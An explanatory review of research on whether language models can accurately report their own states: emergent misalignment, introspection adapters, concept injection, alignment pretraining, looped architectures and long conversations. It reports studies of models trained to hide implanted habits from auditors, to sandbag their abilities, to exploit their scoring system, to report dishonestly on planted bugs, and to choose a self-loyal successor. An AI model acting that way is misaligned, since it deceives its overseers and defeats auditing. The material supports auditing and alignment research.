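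In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) changed models' behaviour twice and checked their self-reports each time. They first fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in many other ways, which is called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' replies to provocative prompts and asked them to rate themselves, for instance as harmless or harmful. The scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 and are averaged over the three sizes.

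| | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models had rated themselves close to 0. The models' self-ratings rose and fell with their behaviour, which a fixed self-description wouldn't do. The trivia experiment may be flawed, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself harmful for that reason alone. But the models trained on code hadn't been taught to give wrong answers, and their ratings moved in the same directions.

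The models' self-ratings matched the direction of the changes in their behaviour better than the size of those changes. After training on correct answers, the trivia models rated themselves nearly harmless while many of their replies were still harmful. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies. But the full-size GPT-4.1 returned almost to its original behaviour, with a harmfulness score of 0.18, while the mini and nano versions didn't. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have concluded too early that the repair had worked.

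### One adapter for hundreds of models

If a model can state a habit after training on the habit alone, training on true reports might make it state such habits more reliably. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it describe its own habit. The adapter can't succeed by learning one self-description, because the correct answer is different for almost every version. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the task in a formula:

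parameters of version i = original parameters + τᵢ

The adapter has to turn τᵢ, the change that fine-tuning made, into a sentence.

Shenoy's group tested the adapter on the 56 models in AuditBench, whose developers had implanted worrying habits and trained the models not to disclose them. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator with access to the adapter found the habit in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter also worked on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model's answers disclosed 16 of 52 implanted habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but they never mentioned the aim behind all the habits, which was to get high scores.

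Many of the reports are false. With the adapter, two models that hid their abilities on purpose reported something of this kind in 33.0% of answers. AuditBench models, which conceal other bad habits but not their abilities, did so in 15.8%. A single report is therefore weak evidence, but a high rate over many answers can help an auditor decide where to look.

With the adapter, the model is better at describing what fine-tuning has changed than what was there before. It named a habit in only 8% to 10% of answers when the habit was present in the original model throughout the adapter's training, compared with 22% to 26% when the habit came later. Without the adapter the rate was zero, so some of the skill carries over to habits that were already there.

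Among Qwen3 models with this training, correct descriptions of new habits rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, all sizes stayed below 10%. This is better evidence for an effect of scale than the comparisons in the previous section, because the models come from one family and had the same report training. Larger models may also just be better at putting a habit into words, but size helped only when combined with the report training.

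### The phase that produces detection

Reports of injected concepts also depend on training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3.1-32B to find which training stage produces these reports. Its developers publish a version of the model from the end of each stage. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO) after fine-tuning on example answers and before reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

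After pretraining and after fine-tuning, the model claimed to detect thoughts whether or not there were any. It could first tell the difference after DPO. The group then ran their own versions of DPO training with 5,000 pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Developers' fine-tuning on example answers | −11.5 |
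| Developers' DPO | +9.8 |
| Group's own DPO | +14.4 |
| Same pairs, with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Same pairs, with better and worse swapped | −21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the better answers alone | −13.5 |

The contrast between good and bad answers matters more than their content. The model still learned to detect injected thoughts when any one subject, such as maths or safety, was left out of the training data, so it didn't need training examples about injected thoughts.

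DPO may work by teaching the model to answer "no" by default. Before post-training, Gemma 3-27B answered "yes" in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. Afterwards it normally says "no", but an injection can override this. The features that produce the "no" respond much more weakly to injections in the model before post-training, which suggests that post-training builds part of the mechanism. Macar's group don't know how DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected answers does this, and the effect in OLMo is small. Even in the group's own DPO run, the model both detected and correctly named the injected concept in only 7% of trials. The default is also less robust than a false-alarm rate of zero suggests, because the prompts number their trials and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

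Post-training also hides some of the ability. It teaches models to refuse harmful requests and often to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. In another test, they trained five models to prefer answers that affirm inner states, or something that plays the same role, over answers that deny them. Most then detected more injections, with few additional false alarms. By contrast, training on an emotional tone produced many false alarms.

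This result complicates the distinction between teaching a model what to say and making its reports accurate. The pairs taught the models only what to say, yet the models got better at a task whose right answer depends on their internal state, presumably because a trained denial had been blocking reports that the network could support. No one has shown that the affirmations in the pairs are true, and this result doesn't either, but it does mean that a model's trained denials aren't good evidence of what it can detect.

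Macar and colleagues brought out more of the ability with a single vector added to Gemma's activations at one layer. They trained it on 8,000 examples of correct yes and no reports. On 100 concepts that weren't in the training, the vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points and correct naming after detection by about 55, with no false alarms. The group think it mainly makes the model more likely to report an injection it has detected, because the detection mechanism hardly changed. They also summarise work by Rivera and Africa, whose trained adapter reached 95.5% detection but weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests.

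These reports do change with the state, since the experimenters decide in each trial whether to inject anything, but the skill may still be narrow. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey writes that the most prosaic explanation of his results is that separate circuits each support one narrow ability, and that his experiments provide no evidence of a general ability. If that explanation is right, a model trained to notice injected words may be no better at noticing why it gave a bad answer.

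### Text about AI and the conduct of models

Training can also change a model's behaviour to fit a description of AI. Pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI, and some researchers worry that models learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most mentions of AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AIs in risky situations, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

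The group then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

| Pretraining text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
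|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the other questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model that picks at random chooses the bad action half the time, so 51% doesn't show a preference for it, and the extra documents made no difference on the second set of questions. After post-training, the model with the bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text. Removing ordinary text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices, which is better evidence against including it.

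The effect of the good examples also survived post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the bad action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers may not need to start early, because adding the documents in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout (15.2% compared with 13.2% after post-training). Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

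Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a crude measure of how a model behaves. A model that has read thousands of stories in which the AI makes the good choice may recognise the good option without being any more likely to take it when running a company's computers. Their budget allowed only one training run per condition, and their post-training was simpler than at leading companies. They also found that the good examples didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment.

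Later work extends this experiment more than it checks it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the idea to compassion for animals and compares training on documents with training on questions and answers. But the document-trained model saw 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other model saw only 0.19 million, so the comparison can't show which format is better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) criticises earlier methods for never demonstrating the desired assistant's behaviour during pretraining. It inserts such demonstrations at different stages in 3-billion-parameter models and gives all the models the same post-training. Its tests include attempts to trick the models into breaking their rules.

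Good conduct of this kind doesn't require self-knowledge. Tice's group measured what the models chose, not whether they could describe their own tendencies. A model that had read about trustworthy AIs would probably call itself trustworthy, and if it also behaved well, the description would be correct. Vaugrante's group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. An experimenter could find out what this model's description is based on by fine-tuning it the same way until it behaved badly, then asking it to describe itself again. If it still called itself trustworthy, it would be repeating what it had read about AI.

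## Could architecture or context length improve self-modelling?

Training can make a model's self-reports more accurate only if the states they describe can influence its words. Some sceptics argue that in a transformer they can't. They say that information in a forward pass moves only upwards through the layers, and that the model then keeps only the chosen token. They conclude that a model explaining what it was doing a moment ago can only reread its own text and make up a plausible story.

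But the model also keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, and later tokens can read them. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* credits this point to a post by Janus. The point is correct, but it doesn't mean that later tokens can read every earlier state. As the blog post *information flow in transformers* explains, only some later operations can use a value that a transformer has computed.

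### What a later token can read

In a four-layer model, each layer makes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. When the model processes token B after token A, layer 3 can therefore read what layer 2 produced at token A, but layer 2 can't.

| State at token A | Layers that can read it at token B |
|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| After layer 2 | 3 and 4 |
| After layer 3 | 4 |
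| After layer 4 | None |

Suppose the top layer at token A gives "Paris" a slightly higher probability than "Lyon", and the model writes "Paris". The top layer's result reaches token B only as the word "Paris", which doesn't show that the choice was close. The top layer at token B can read token A's state from just below the top, which may contain both candidates, but no layers remain to process that information.

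Each time the model moves information from one token to another, it uses a layer, so a longer text gives it more states to read without adding layers to process them.

In Llama 3.1-8B, 12 layers at later tokens can read the result of layer 20, but only one can read the result of layer 31. The version they read is reduced, because each layer stores values of 1,024 numbers for a vector of 4,096. The number of remaining layers may explain why Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model, where it has already formed concepts but still has layers left to report them. Lederman and Mahowald's results also suggest that models use information from earlier tokens in this way, since Qwen's detection rate barely changed when the injection stopped before the answer began.

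### The reportable part of a model's state

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a much more detailed account of what a model can report, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and a person can report only the small part that enters a shared "workspace" available to many other processes.

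To look for something similar in Claude, they measured how a small change in a layer's vector affects what the model is likely to say, now or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂(final vector at this or a later token) / ∂(vector at this layer)

over 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's vector by J and then converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say. Each word also has its own direction in the layer. The group call the vectors that a few of these directions can form, usually at most 25, the J-space.

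They then swapped one word's direction for another's inside the model and left the rest of the vector alone.

| Task | Swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the sport you thought of | Soccer → rugby | Soccer → rugby |
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider → ant | 8 → 6 |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of this Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez → Hugo |
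| Continue this Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Still in Spanish |

In 50 questions like the one about spiders, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The last row of the table suggests that Claude can write fluent Spanish without the J-space but needs it to name the language or reason about it.

The J-space is a small part of the model's state. When the researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, the J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

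Some of this follows from the definition, because the method looks for directions that affect what the model says. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the same directions will carry unspoken steps of reasoning, or that other tasks will work without them. The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the group warn that it captures the workspace incompletely.

One experiment directly tests the route from earlier tokens. The researchers injected a concept while Claude read the user's message, began its answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, and let it finish by naming the thought. Claude named the right concept in up to 54% of trials. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best at copying J-space directions from token to token, the rate fell to 9%. Switching off the same number of random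 heads in the same layers didn't lower it. This is evidence that Claude can read an earlier state, but the experiment didn't test whether it can tell when someone has changed one, because Claude didn't have to decide whether there was a thought.

Most of the J-space also represents things other than the model itself. A model that names the vector for "spider" is only putting a representation of an animal into words, which Zou and colleagues don't count as introspection. The best candidate for a representation of the model's own state comes from a test in which Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 30% of trials before post-training and 82% after it, but never when Claude was told to think about the concept. Gurnee's group interpret this as self-monitoring,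 but call that interpretation speculative because they haven't shown that the failure itself causes the word to appear. If their interpretation is right, post-training produced most of the effect, since the architecture was the same before and after.

### What loops and feedback would open

Running the stack twice would let more layers read token A's late states. In the four-layer example, all four layers of the second pass at token B could read what the top layer produced at token A in the first pass. Later tokens still could not read the result of the second pass, just as they cannot read the top layer's result in an ordinary eight-layer model.

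The Full-Bandwidth Transformer removes this restriction by passing the top vector on to the next token. In the example, the model could then represent that "Paris" only just beat "Lyon" and use all its layers to put this into words. But a model may not learn to use this route, and no one seems to have tested such a model for introspection.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined what two looped models do with the extra access. Given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, Ouro represents "Italy" in the second of its four passes and again in the third. Each pass ends by turning its result into something close to a prediction of the next word, so the vector doesn't carry "Italy" across, and the next pass works out the country again.

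A change made in one pass therefore tends to disappear. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept in the second pass only, the answer changed to match in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when they repeated the swap in every remaining pass. In the failed trials, the original answer recovered by the last pass. This recovery may help reasoning by correcting errors, but it is a poor basis for introspection, because a pass that recomputes its contents keeps little record of what the previous one contained.

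Huginn, the other looped model, was also recomputing the answer rather than storing it. It receives the original input again at every pass, and an answer that appears in the second or third pass stays readable through all 16. But when the researchers cut off the input halfway, the answer's median rank among possible words fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about chance.

Ouro's developers also claim that the model's reasoning traces agree better with its answers than written reasoning does. These traces are the model's internal states after each pass, which researchers can convert into provisional answers. High agreement is unsurprising in the later passes, because training scored the output of every pass. Wang and Reid found that the third pass already predicts the same word as the fourth for 92% of tokens. The traces could help people check how an answer developed, but the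 model itself may be unable to describe them. Agreement between intermediate and final results doesn't show self-knowledge, since a pocket calculator's results agree in the same way.

### Tests on looped and recurrent models

Wang and Reid also ran two tests of reporting, with an ordinary transformer for comparison. In the first, they replaced a concept that the model was about to name. In the second, they injected a concept unrelated to what the model was computing.

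| | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-3.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers run per token | 64, all different | 192 (48 run four times) | 68 (four run 16 times, four run once) |
| Replacement among the five likeliest answers | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Injected concept is the likeliest answer | 0% | 31% | 0% |

Looping alone can't explain the second result, because Huginn also loops and failed completely. Wang and Reid point to Ouro's training, which scored the model after every pass, unlike the training of the other two models. With only three models, any other difference between them could be responsible, and Wang and Reid acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from those of training and size. Qwen's failure is also weak evidence that ordinary transformers can't name injected concepts, since Claude and several open models have done so.

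*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) ran a similar test on models with a fixed-size recurrent memory. It injected a word into that memory and supplied the start of the model's report. Nemotron named the word in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101. Two ordinary transformers, which have no such memory and so can't take the same injection, did so in 0 of 101 and 2 of 99. But two earlier Mamba models scored 0 and 4 out of 99, so recurrent memory alone isn't enough. The paper notes that the test doesn't measure whether a model would notice the injection unprompted, because it supplies the start of the report.

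No one seems to have compared introspection across architectures in otherwise matched models. Wang and Reid call for controlled training runs with small looped models that differ only in how one pass connects to the next. A test of looping itself would also need a non-looped model with the same training.

### Training a network to predict itself

Engineers can also add an output that predicts the network's own activations. In 2024 Premakumar and colleagues trained small networks to do this alongside their main task, and the networks became simpler. A network can reduce its prediction error by learning more about its activations or by making them easier to predict, and the second would explain the result. A language model trained this way might become easier to describe without getting better at introspection, and it could lose useful complexity. The experiments don't show whether this would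 happen, because the small networks didn't have to put anything into words.

Gurnee and colleagues found that training a language model's statements about itself can change the internal states behind its behaviour. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested the model without interruptions, on cases where an agent had planted a software bug and the model had to report on the work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose back to 0.22 when they removed the directions for ethical words that the training had made more active.

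### Self-reports over a long conversation

A longer context window lets a model access more of its earlier states by keeping more keys and values available. When software replaces old text with a summary, it also deletes that text's keys and values, so the model has only the summary to work from. Removing the written reasoning from earlier turns, as software does with Qwen3, deletes the keys and values for that reasoning too. If the user then asks how the model reached its answer, the model has to reconstruct an explanation.

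In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) tested whether self-reports follow a model's state as a conversation goes on. He had Llama 3.2-3B hold 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters such as meal planning. After each turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, he asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was.

To measure the corresponding internal state, he had the model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad, and took the difference between the average activations. He then measured how far the activations for the model's latest reply lay in that direction. This defines "happy" as a pattern of activations and doesn't assume that the model feels anything.

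The ratings that the model actually wrote were almost useless, because it kept giving the same few numbers. Martorell instead used the probabilities it gave to all ten digits:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + ... + 9 × P(9)

The table shows how well these ratings matched the internal measure. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rank the replies in the same order. The last column shows the change, from the first turn to the tenth, in how much of the variation in the ratings the internal measure accounts for.

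| State | Correlation | Change in share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | +27 points |
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | +31 points |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | −28 points |
| Focus | 0.40 | +17 points |

As conversations got longer, ratings became more accurate for three states and less accurate for the fourth. Larger models also did better in some cases, and the explained share reached about 93% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. But ten turns of very short messages fall far below the limit of a modern context window, so the experiment can't show what happens after 100,000 tokens.

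The correlations also don't show whether the model bases its ratings on its internal state or on the text it has written. A cheerful reply probably scores high on the internal measure, but its cheerfulness is also visible in the text. Martorell's stronger evidence is that adding the "happy" direction to the activations raised the happiness rating, and the same worked for the other three states. But, as with the vectors for risk-taking, the added vector could produce both the happy language and the high rating.

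### Drift and the transcript

A model's account of itself can also change over a long conversation. Martorell cites a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which models' identities drifted, and larger models drifted more. Another study found that models follow their initial instructions less closely as their attention to those instructions fades. Such drift is an error only if the account stops matching the model's state. In Martorell's conversations, reported interest rose along with its internal measure, so a constant report would have been less accurate. Reported wellbeing also rose, but its internal measure stayed flat.

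Claude may represent internally that a conversation has drifted even when the text doesn't mention it. Gurnee's group gave Sonnet 4.5 twelve conversations, each roughly one to eight thousand tokens long, in which the assistant gradually stopped behaving like Claude. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the J-space just before the assistant's next reply, but they never did in the model before post-training. However, a different model wrote these conversations, so Sonnet may have detected text unlike its own.

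A model with a long context window can reread its earlier answers, count its mistakes and correctly conclude that it is unreliable at algebra. This is useful self-modelling but not introspection, since another model with the same transcript could reach the same conclusion.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this distinction into a test. A model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, was high or low. Other models judge the same sentence from the same prompt. If the first model has access to its own state, it should judge more accurately than the others. Researchers could run the same comparison in long conversations by changing a model's state early on, leaving the text as it was, and asking about the change after 1,000 tokens and again after 100,000. Only the model's own cache would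 contain the answer, so another model given only the transcript should do no better than chance.
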